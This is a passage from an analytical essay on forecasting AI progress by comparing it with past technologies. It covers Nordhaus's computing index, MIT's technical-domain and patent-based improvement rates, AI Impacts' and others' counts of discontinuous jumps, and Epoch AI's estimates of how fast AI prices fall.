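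Measuring a function over such a long period also requires changing the test. Nordhaus used addition speed for the early machines, formulas combining speed and memory for the middle of the series, and suites of programs for modern computers, then linked the results into one index. AI researchers face a similar problem when models become too capable for a benchmark to measure further progress.

To check the links in his index, Nordhaus had a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a clerk by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index, a close match after so many changes of measure. But the test covers only arithmetic, which the earliest machines could already do. No clerk could have done the tasks in modern benchmark suites, such as simulating a car crash, in any reasonable time, so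 Nordhaus thinks the index probably understates progress.

Different tests of the same function can also produce different rates. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose at a log rate of 0.52 on WorldBench, a test of personal computers, and 0.62 on Nordhaus's index. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a wider gap between two common measures since the 1940s. Instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold about every five years, a log rate of 0.46, while arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second per dollar took 7.7 years to grow tenfold, a log rate of 0.30.

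Nordhaus's record stops in 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends it to cloud computing and newer types of chip, and finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. A donor series that ends with Nordhaus's data would miss this slowdown.

### The MIT collection of technical domains

Magee's group at MIT later assembled a broader collection. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) analysed 28 technical domains, each described well by an exponential trend. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) added hybrid corn and magnetic materials and published the data, with one performance metric for each domain.

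The log rates in the original 28 domains range from 0.03 for electric motors to 0.65 for optical communications. Hybrid corn is slower than any of them, at 0.01, and the median of all 30 is about 0.15. Ten domains have rates between 0.14 and 0.33, where the Performance Curve Database has no technologies. The collection is therefore a useful supplement for forecasting a technology that improves faster than chemicals but more slowly than computer chips.

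A domain is narrower than a function, because its products must also use the same scientific principles. Lighting, for example, splits into incandescent bulbs, which improved at 0.05, and LEDs, which improved at 0.36. Sending information by electrical cable improved at 0.14 between 1858 and 1983, and by optical fibre at 0.65 between 1988 and 2002. A forecaster in 1983 with 125 years of cable data would have had no reason to expect the rate for fibre. Using domains therefore reintroduces some of the problem that functional series were supposed to solve.

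The choice of metric matters here too. Several technologies in this collection also appear in the Performance Curve Database, which Farmer and Lafond used to estimate how fast their costs fell.

| Technology | Metric in the MIT collection | Log rate of performance | Log rate of cost in Farmer and Lafond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 0.09 | −0.04 |
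| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 0.43 | −0.45 |
| Hard disks | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 0.32 | −0.58 |
| DNA sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.29 | −0.84 |

The solar and memory figures agree well, even though the two memory series measure different things. The hard disk figures differ, partly because a disk can become cheaper without storing more in the same space. Both DNA sequencing series measure cost, so they probably differ because they cover different periods. The MIT series has seven points and ends in 2004, before a new generation of sequencing machines cut prices sharply. Only nine of the 30 metrics include cost, and a forecaster of AI prices should probably start with those.

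The series also contain few observations. Triulzi and Magee list 398 across the 30 domains, with five each for 3D printing and fuel cells. To estimate the rates, the researchers used only observations that set a new record and, where the series was long enough, only those after 1976. Using only records is sensible for measuring the best available technology, but a series of records can never fall, which makes progress look smoother than it was. These data are therefore a poor guide to how large the errors in an AI forecast might be.

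The collection adds some evidence on whether time or effort drives progress, which past costs alone could not settle. An earlier version of the analysis, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), measured effort by the number of patents. Performance grew exponentially even in domains where patenting did not. That favours Moore's law over laws based on effort, and suggests that AI could keep improving at the same rate even if investment grew more slowly. The evidence isn't strong, though, because patent counts are a crude measure of effort.

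### Predicting a rate from patents

Most technologies have no long record of performance, but patents exist for almost every field. *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) divides 97% of the US patent system into 1,757 domains and uses patent data to predict an improvement rate for each.

The researchers found each domain's patents by looking for overlap between US and international patent classes. The milling machine domain, for instance, consists of the patents that appear in both US class 409 and international class B23C.

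The prediction is based on citations between patents, which link millions of them into a network. A patent is central if many chains of citations run through it, connecting older inventions to newer ones. Since some patents would be central by chance, the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rearranged networks, then ranked it against patents from the same year. The predictor for a domain is the average centrality of the patents that its patents cite. Domains that build on central inventions tend to improve faster.

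Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, chose centrality after testing many other predictors on the 30 measured domains. They repeatedly fitted a regression to a random half of the domains and used it to predict the other half. Centrality was the most reliable predictor and explained 64% of the variance in improvement rates. Benson and Magee's earlier measure, based on how often other patents cite a domain's patents within three years, had a correlation of 0.76 with the rates, so it explained 58% of the variance. The number of patents in a domain predicted its improvement rate poorly.

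The regression explains 64% of the variance, but its errors for individual technologies are still large. In the measured and predicted rates that Triulzi and Magee publish, the median prediction is off by a factor of about 1.5, and nine of the 30 are off by more than a factor of two. A predicted log rate of 0.30 implies a 20-fold improvement in ten years, but if the true rate is 1.5 times lower or higher, the improvement is 7-fold or 90-fold. Errors for new domains are likely to be larger, since the final regression was fitted to all 30 of these.

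The regression makes one of its worst predictions for electronic computation, the measured domain closest to AI. It predicts a rate of 1.02, but the measured rate is 0.33. Electronic computation also has the highest centrality of the 30 domains, so this large error is at the end of the scale where one would expect to find software.

### The distribution of predicted rates

According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the predicted rates range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for systems that exchange information across several channels. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. The domains that improve faster than computer chips are mostly software and algorithms.

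It is unclear whether 216% is an ordinary percentage, which would mean performance roughly triples each year, or a log rate of 2.16, which would mean it rises almost ninefold. The earlier MIT papers use log rates. MIT News gives the predicted rate for chips as 36.5% in one place and 42% in another, and mixing the two units could explain most of the difference, because a log rate of 0.365 is an ordinary increase of 44%. The distinction hardly matters for slow technologies, but anyone comparing the fastest domains with AI should first check the unit in the original data.

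A more basic problem is that these rates are regression predictions, which vary less than the outcomes they predict. The distribution leaves out the 36% of variance that centrality doesn't explain. Some domains predicted to improve slowly must in fact be improving quickly, and vice versa.

The dataset's advantage over every collection discussed so far is that it includes patents on technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded, so survivorship has much less influence on which domains appear. Some survivorship bias remains, because the 30 domains used in the regression had long performance records, and people rarely keep such records for failed technologies.

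### Whether a predicted rate can be a donor

A predicted rate cannot serve as a donor in the usual sense, because it has no history to match. A forecaster could draw a line at the predicted rate and treat that as the history, but the method would then have nothing to work with. Suppose the logarithm of donor $j$'s performance, starting from zero, is $r_jt$. The composite is

$$\sum_j w_jr_jt=\bar r\,t,$$

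where $\bar r$ is the weighted average rate. If AI's log rate has been 0.5 so far, all the weight on a donor with a rate of 0.5 fits AI exactly as well as equal weights on donors with rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Every well-fitting composite gives the same forecast, which is AI's own rate extended into the future. With 1,757 such donors, the fit would look superb and the donors would have contributed nothing.

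A predicted rate is more useful as a starting estimate, which the forecaster combines with AI's own short record, weighting each by its precision. That requires knowing how accurate the prediction is for software, which nobody has measured. None of the 30 domains is software, and Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods. The predicted rates near 200%, if they are log rates, are also about three times the highest measured log rate used to fit the regression, 0.65. Software may well improve fastest, but the evidence for this is a pattern among physical devices.

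Patents also record software progress unevenly. Benson and Magee note that patent law excludes some discoveries, such as Maxwell's equations, and that companies keep others secret. Both limits apply to machine learning, where an important advance may be a mathematical idea or an undisclosed training method. Researchers also publish many advances as papers or free code without patenting them.

Changes in patenting practice can affect the estimates even when the technology hasn't changed. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, calculated separate rates from patents up to 2005 and patents up to 2013 because patenting practice in their field changed after 2005. US courts have changed the rules for software patents more than once, so estimates for software need at least the same check.

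The age of the patent data may be the biggest obstacle to using them for modern AI. Triulzi and Magee's data end in 2015, two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A rate estimated from these data describes earlier machine learning, whose patents may have little to do with how quickly current models improve.

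## Compilations of sudden jumps in progress

A constant rate of improvement, like those inferred from patents, cannot represent sudden jumps, so a forecaster needs a separate record of them. The best-known record is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020. It collects possible jumps from the history of other technologies. AI Impacts compiled it to learn whether AI is likely to advance abruptly on its way to human-level ability.

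The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred years. Ten events produced a jump of over a century that the researchers also judged a clear break from an established trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. At each new data point, the researchers decided what the trend had been so far, usually a straight line or an exponential, and took its average yearly progress $r$. They worked out how many years of that progress the new step represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. For a linear trend,

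$$D=\frac{y_2-y_1}{r}-(t_2-t_1),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the previous and new records and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their dates. For an exponential trend, logarithms replace the raw values. Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a jump.

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the warmest known superconductor worked at 35 kelvin in 1986, and a new ceramic worked at 93 kelvin in 1987. The record had previously risen by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the new ceramic was $(93-35)/0.41-1$, or about 140, years ahead of the previous trend.

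That figure depends on which trend the researchers used. From 1986 onwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same step would equal only nine years of progress, too little to count as a jump. AI Impacts generally accepted a faster trend only from its third point, so it took two jumps in a row to raise the expected rate. This is probably why the second transatlantic telegraph cable counts as an enormous jump even though it came just eight years after the first.

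*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. For each event, the table gives the size of the jump in one of the trends it affected.

| Event | Measure | Size (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
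| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
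| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The shape of the assumed trend can affect the size of a jump even more than the trend's slope. By Grace's rough figures, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equals about 5,600 years of earlier progress if the trend was exponential, or about three million years if it was linear. Nuclear weapons are a huge jump either way, but the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, is less clearly a large one. Its jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13 if ship sizes were following an accelerating curve, as the Royal Navy's largest ships seemed to be.

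The forecaster Nuño Sempere studied the same ship in *Discontinuous Progress* and got about 40 years by comparing lengths. Using length instead of weight shouldn't matter much if both trends are exponential, because weight grows roughly as the cube of length. Switching from length to weight triples both the logarithm of the jump and the yearly log rate, so their ratio, the number of years, stays the same. The tenfold disagreement probably comes mostly from which earlier ships each study used for comparison.

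### Why the totals differ

AI Impacts has published several totals, mainly because one event can produce jumps in several trends. The Eiffel Tower, for example, appears in more than one trend for the height of structures. Grace considers the number of events more meaningful than the number of jumps, since anyone can raise the number of jumps by defining more trends that are nearly the same. The totals also depend on whether they include jumps from unclear trends. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

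| What is counted | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Events behind all jumps | 63 | 29 |
| Events behind robust jumps | 15 | 10 |

The summary sometimes refers to "53 events", which are the 63 minus the ten in the bottom right corner. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, which looks like a mistake. The land speed record has no jumps if its whole history counts as one linear trend, and four if it counts as several. Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten large events.

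AI Impacts also gives two versions of the yearly rate of large robust jumps. The average across trends is 0.1% a year. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, but this gives most weight to ancient records with thousands of years of poor data. Over a decade, the two rates imply chances of about 1% and 0.2%. The higher rate is the more sensible of the two for a modern technology, though it comes from a sample of trends chosen for their jumps.

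Rare jumps can still account for much of a technology's progress. On average, large robust jumps made up 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. A forecast that assumes smooth progress could therefore be nearly right in almost every year and still badly underestimate the total.

### How much a year of progress is worth

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes it possible to compare technologies as different as ships and superconductors, but a year of progress is a much bigger improvement in some fields than in others. If a measure triples overnight, the jump is worth $\ln 3/\ln 1.02$, or about 55 years of progress, in a field growing 2% a year, but only about three years in one growing 40% a year. AI Impacts would list the 55-year jump as a discontinuity and leave out the three-year one.

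| Yearly growth before the jump | Years equal to a threefold jump | Jump equal to 10 years | Jump equal to 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55 | 1.2-fold | 7-fold |
| 10% | 12 | 2.6-fold | 14,000-fold |
| 40% | 3 | 29-fold | 400-trillion-fold |
| Tenfold | 0.5 | 10-billion-fold | $10^{100}$-fold |

A fast-moving technology can therefore rarely have a large discontinuity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls roughly 13-fold each year, so even a sudden hundredfold drop would equal less than two years of progress. If later trends were faster, measuring jumps in years of progress may also help explain why seven of the nine robust events since 1900 in Grace's count happened by 1960.

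AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump in either that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the chart. The neural network AlexNet won a 2012 image-labeling contest with an error rate only a few years ahead of the trend, which was just two years old. These results are weak evidence about whether AI can improve suddenly, since a very large step in a fast field can equal only a few years of progress.

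A forecaster can convert a jump's size in years back to a log ratio by multiplying it by the earlier trend's log growth rate. For the threefold jump on a 2% trend, $55\times0.02=1.1$, about the natural logarithm of 3. AI Impacts' spreadsheets include the growth rates needed for this calculation.

### Which measures jump

Of the 88 jumps, 73 come from the 16 trends, out of 38, that AI Impacts classed as product features, meaning qualities such as a ship's size that are useful but aren't the main purpose of the product. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, contain only two jumps, neither representing more than a century of progress.

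For AI, the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values that training sets) is a feature in this sense, while success at useful tasks is closer to performance. A forecaster of task performance should therefore not use the rate at which ship sizes jumped. Koh and Magee's long series on energy and information functions support this, since they showed no sudden jumps in capability.

Prices may jump even less often, though AI Impacts looked at few price trends. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares costs per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton, while TNT cost about $10,500. The largest jump in explosive power on record therefore brought no clear improvement in cost, at least at first. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figure covers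 the whole bomb.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that had to pass a threshold before it affected the record. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ship, so the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can reach another continent only if it is already travelling far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

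Measures of AI progress can jump for the same reason. If a benchmark gives credit only for finishing a whole task, scores may stay near zero while models improve steadily at the individual steps, then rise quickly once models can complete every step. A forecaster who has data on the steps may be able to predict the jump.

A jump often marks the start of faster progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Growth in the record temperature for superconductivity rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year, and growth in the airspeed record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year after a 1956 flight. But on many measures of size, no ship surpassed the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and no structure surpassed the height of the tallest pyramid for almost four thousand. Grace describes the link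 between jumps and faster progress as a quick observation that needs checking. A forecaster who allows for a jump should try both a return to the old rate and a switch to a new one, since the two forecasts soon diverge.

### The selection problem and Sempere's survey

AI Impacts collected suggestions of sudden jumps through questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and a bounty for examples, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. It then favoured measures that had data and seemed likely to contain jumps. It left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts therefore calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. It also warns that it studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

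Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, but that figure cannot serve as the chance that AI will have one. Sempere sought a fairer estimate from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. The sample was 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, ranging from aviation to the portable gas stove. For each one, Sempere mostly read the article and judged whether progress had ever jumped, without requiring a numerical series.

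Sempere later posted the full table in reply to an online *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. The table lists 19 technologies with a plausible jump, 13 that might have had one and 18 that probably had none. Sempere rated 12 of the jumps as big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps across the 50 technologies. The list has less survivorship bias than most donor pools and includes perpetual motion machines, which never worked. But Wikipedia's editors wrote mostly about technologies that mattered, and a reader looking for jumps may be quick to see them.

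Some of the ratings are open to dispute. Sempere rated the invention of the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, as a possible big jump in transistor technology. A commenter on the table pointed out that, in Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing fell at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET appeared in 1959. Both judgements can be right, because a component can change abruptly while the function it serves improves steadily.

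To compare the survey with AI Impacts' results, Sempere assumed that a closer study would confirm a third of the 12 big jumps as large and robust. That leaves four technologies in 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to 10%. Excluding printing, the average time from a technology's beginning (or from 1750, if it was older) to its first big jump was 88 years. From this Sempere estimated that technologies that jump at all have about a 1% chance of doing so each year, which implies about 0.1% a year for technologies in general.

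This matches AI Impacts' rate, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because the confirmed share of one third was an assumption and AI Impacts' sample should have produced a higher rate. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, and a contributor to that investigation commented that three had shown jumps, all large and robust. That suggests a confirmed share above one third, but eight cases are too few to settle it, and some of the categories were so broad that they gave many chances to find a jump.

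For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if there is one, a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Together these imply a chance of about 5% over ten years. Sempere admitted that the adjustment was based on forecasting experience and not derived from principles. One participant in the later conversation accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some time in a field's history, but gave a far lower chance for the specific question about AI. Another noted that a jump at any time is much more likely than one at a particular point, such as when AI reaches general intelligence.

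### Jumps in progress and jumps in spending

Sempere raised the AI estimate partly because GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. Commenters disagreed. One argued that GPT-3 had continued a known relationship between a model's size and how well it predicts text. On this view, if GPT-3 was ahead of schedule, the cause was a jump in spending, which a forecaster can model separately. Another replied that the researchers' expectations were irrelevant, and that the test should be how far GPT-3 improved on the best earlier model and when. A third recalled that several of the jumps AI Impacts had identified came from sudden investment.

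A series of results over time includes jumps from any cause, so a donor's history should keep those caused by spending. But budgets are often easier to predict than discoveries. If AI developers are already spending close to what they can raise, a sudden increase in spending is less likely to cause a jump, and the historical rate of jumps would be too high for AI.

The commenter who favoured separating the two tested the idea with a hypothetical American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. Computing power for AI was then growing so fast that this spending would have put the project just under four years ahead of trend, too little to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

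The effects of spending and discovery are hard to separate in the case of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that physicists mostly came to think a bomb was plausible only around 1939, and that the United States then spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on building one. The spending seems to have caused the jump, but it may also have been a response to the prospect of it, since a small budget spread over decades made little sense once physicists knew how much energy was available.

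### Records in nine fields

AI Impacts and Sempere both started from known achievements. Two datasets published in 2026 start from large sets of attempts or products, the vast majority of which broke no record. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 lap speeds. About 85% of the solutions are submissions to Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. The AI domain has only 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks.

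Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and counted an attempt as a record if it beat every earlier one by any margin. They found three regularities in all nine domains. The first is that, measured in attempts, most records came in quick bursts, separated by a few very long waits that made up most of the total.

They also found that records accumulated at a rate between two simple predictions. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the $n$th would be the best so far with probability $1/n$, and the expected number of records after $n$ attempts would be

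$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx\ln n+0.58.$$

A thousand attempts would yield only seven or eight records. If each attempt instead had a constant chance of beating the best, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts, $n$. The real counts grew faster than the logarithm of $n$ but more slowly than $n$ itself.

The remaining regularity is that records cluster. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. Clustering also makes some tasks progress much faster than others in the same domain. If records were independent, the variance of their number could not exceed the mean, but in the data the variance grew roughly as the square of the mean.

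To explain all three, Yin and Wang built a model in which each attempt is either a completely new solution or a change to one component of the current best. After a successful change, attention moves to the next component, where improvement may still be easy, so one record tends to lead to others. In this model the number of records grows roughly as $n/\ln n$. If $Q$ attempts have passed since the last record, the chance of waiting at least $w$ more is approximately

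$$P(W\ge w)\approx\frac{Q}{Q+w},$$

as long as $w$ is small compared with all the attempts so far. After 20 attempts without a record, there is an even chance that the next will take at least 20 more, and a one in ten chance that it will take at least 180.

For AI benchmarks, this means that a stall lengthens the expected wait for a new record but doesn't show that progress has ended. Because tasks differ so much, a composite that averages the histories of many benchmarks may be a poor guide to any one of them. Converting attempts into months also requires a forecast of how many models developers will submit, and that number can change quickly.

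Yin and Wang tested the model's prediction that openness speeds up progress. In a series of programming contests, competitors set about 2.3 times as many records in phases when they could see the best solutions as in phases when they could not. They suggest that there may be a similar difference between AI developers who release their models and those who don't. The contests are only a partial guide to AI, since computing power and money also limit who can improve on the best AI model.

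### Advances in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined commercially available products, using about 1.74 million records from the combined catalogues of two electronics distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They defined a "capability" as one numerical property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the best 1% of new products exceeded, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% from one observed year to the next.

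The researchers chose 29 capabilities by hand and found 63 episodes of one or more consecutive years with an advance. Of these episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the threshold for an advance from about 12% to a doubling. On average, an advance accounted for 79.3% of the improvement over the three years that began with it.

Rare advances would produce similar percentages by chance, so these figures aren't strong evidence for sudden progress. If an advance has an independent probability $p$ each year, the share of episodes that last one year is $1-p$. In the researchers' broader sample of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%, which implies that 89% of episodes would last one year. The hand-picked capabilities may have advanced more often, so the two figures are not directly comparable,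 but 77.8% is no higher than chance could explain. The 79.3% has a similar problem, because every three-year window begins with a year selected for its large gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they still need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

Their forecasting test is more informative. They predicted whether each of the 204 capabilities would advance in a given year, using models trained only on earlier years. One model used four measures of the frontier's own history. Another added 20 indicators of the wider market, such as the mix of products and competition between manufacturers.

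The added indicators made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen non-advance. AUC fell by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074), and it fell in 15 of the 19 test years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 30% to 40% chance, one followed only 10% of the time.

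Even the simpler model had little success at timing advances. The mean squared error of its predicted probabilities was 0.0980. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 test cases, so a constant forecast of 10.9% would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because it uses an average that was known only afterwards. Forecasters should probably use such a base rate for sudden advances and not try to predict the year, unless better data become available. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no price or sales figures, which they suggest might help.

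They also found that, for the median hand-picked capability, only 1.46% of product records reached at least three quarters of the frontier level. If AI is similar, a jump in what the best model can do may take a long time to reach the typical product. However, the figure counts catalogue entries, not sales, and AI use may be far more concentrated on the leading products.

### Why the counts cannot be merged

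The compilations use the word "jump" for different things.

| Compilation | What counts | Minimum size | How time is measured | How cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Progress ahead of an earlier trend | 10 years of earlier progress | Calendar years | Suspected jumps with usable data |
| Sempere | Progress that a reader judges to be abrupt | None fixed | Calendar years | Wikipedia's histories of technology |
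| Yin and Wang | Any attempt that beats all earlier ones | None | Number of attempts | Tasks with a score for every attempt |
| M'Hamdi and Jeong | A rise in the level of the best 1% of products | About 26% | Years of product release | Component properties with enough records |

Suppose a component improves by 30% every year for a decade. AI Impacts would find no discontinuity, because the component never leaves its trend. M'Hamdi and Jeong would find an advance every year, forming one ten-year episode. Yin and Wang would count every product that beat the previous best, which could mean ten records or several hundred. If a component improved by 1% a year and then by 15% in a single year, AI Impacts would record a jump of about 13 years' progress, while M'Hamdi and Jeong would record nothing.

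Superconductors appear in both AI Impacts' and Yin and Wang's data, but the overlap doesn't help convert one count into the other. Yin and Wang divide the materials into 33 chemical families and track records within each. The leap from 35 to 93 kelvin could therefore be between materials in different families, in which case it wouldn't appear as a leap in either. Even within one family, it would count as a single record, the same as an improvement of a tenth of a degree.

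Adding the counts together would therefore be meaningless, but a researcher could apply one definition to the underlying data. The component records are best suited to this because they give dated frontier levels for 204 capabilities. M'Hamdi and Jeong required each capability to have changed noticeably over its history, but the change did not have to be sudden. Applying AI Impacts' formula to these records would therefore give a rate of discontinuities that is not biased by a search for dramatic cases, although it would cover only electronics capabilities with enough years of data to establish a trend.

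## Epoch AI's comparison of AI prices with past technologies

The compilations of jumps include a few measures of what AI can do, but not its price. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, measured that price and compared it with the prices of electricity, computing, lithium batteries and DNA sequencing. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the price of any of the other four technologies fell. A forecaster could take the target series from the report and use the other four technologies as a very small donor pool.

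### The cheapest way to reach a score

The report follows the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a fixed score on a benchmark. If model $m$ scores $S_m$ and costs $c_m(t)$ per question at time $t$, the price of the score $s$ is

$$P_s(t)=\min_{m:\,S_m\ge s}c_m(t),$$

where the minimum covers every model on sale at that time. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so the cost per question is the price of a token times the number of tokens a model uses. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it reasons at length before it answers.

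This is a functional measure like those of Koh and Magee, but it tracks only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A new model can therefore lower the price but never raise it, and one cheap model that narrowly passes the threshold is enough to lower the whole series.

The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. One is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, give an example from this exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. (The first model was probably o3-mini, the smaller version that OpenAI released that January.)

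Prices fell at different rates on different benchmarks, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was not always steady. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

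### A fall that slows at each level

A 725-fold price fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, far more than the 13-fold average, because prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given performance level. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices initially fall 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year, and two years later fall 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They describe the later decline as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but the annual log rate drops from 4.3 to 1.5, about a third of its initial value.

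Epoch AI suggests this happens because a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Another likely reason is that developers first build the most capable model they can, and only later build smaller models that do the same work at lower cost.

The 13-fold figure therefore averages over levels of different ages, and applying it to a single level can produce a large forecasting error. If AI first reached a level two years ago, its price would fall 169-fold over the next two years at 13-fold a year, but only 22-fold at 4.7-fold a year. For a level that a model has just reached, 13-fold a year is too slow. If the log rate declines steadily from 4.3 to 1.5 over the first two years, the price falls about 350-fold in that time.

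This also makes it harder to align the price series by age. An AI price series could start either when commercial AI began or when a model first reached the performance level in question. Electricity's price series has only one starting date, because a kilowatt-hour has always been the same product.

### Turning the comparisons into log rates

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples cannot be ratios of the factors by which prices fell each year. Dividing AI's yearly factor of 13 by 54 gives 0.24, which would mean that the price of electricity roughly quadrupled each year.

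The figures make sense as ratios of log rates. AI's log rate has a size of $\ln 13\approx2.56$, so the rate for electricity is

$$r=\frac{2.56}{54}\approx0.05,$$

or a fall of about 5% a year. The same division gives the other rates in the table. The units are the usual ones for each technology.

| Technology | AI's speed relative to it | Log rate of cost | Yearly fall | Period | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
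| AI | 1 | −2.56 | 92% | Since 2023 | Question, at a fixed score |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | −0.64 | 47% | More than two decades | Length of DNA read |
| Computing | 6 | −0.43 | 35% | 1940–2001 | Standard computation |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | −0.14 | 13% | 1991–2024 | Kilowatt-hour of storage |
| Electricity | 54 | −0.05 | 5% | Century to 1973 | Kilowatt-hour |

AI prices fall as much in three months as DNA sequencing prices fell in an average year, and as much in a week as electricity prices fell in an average year.

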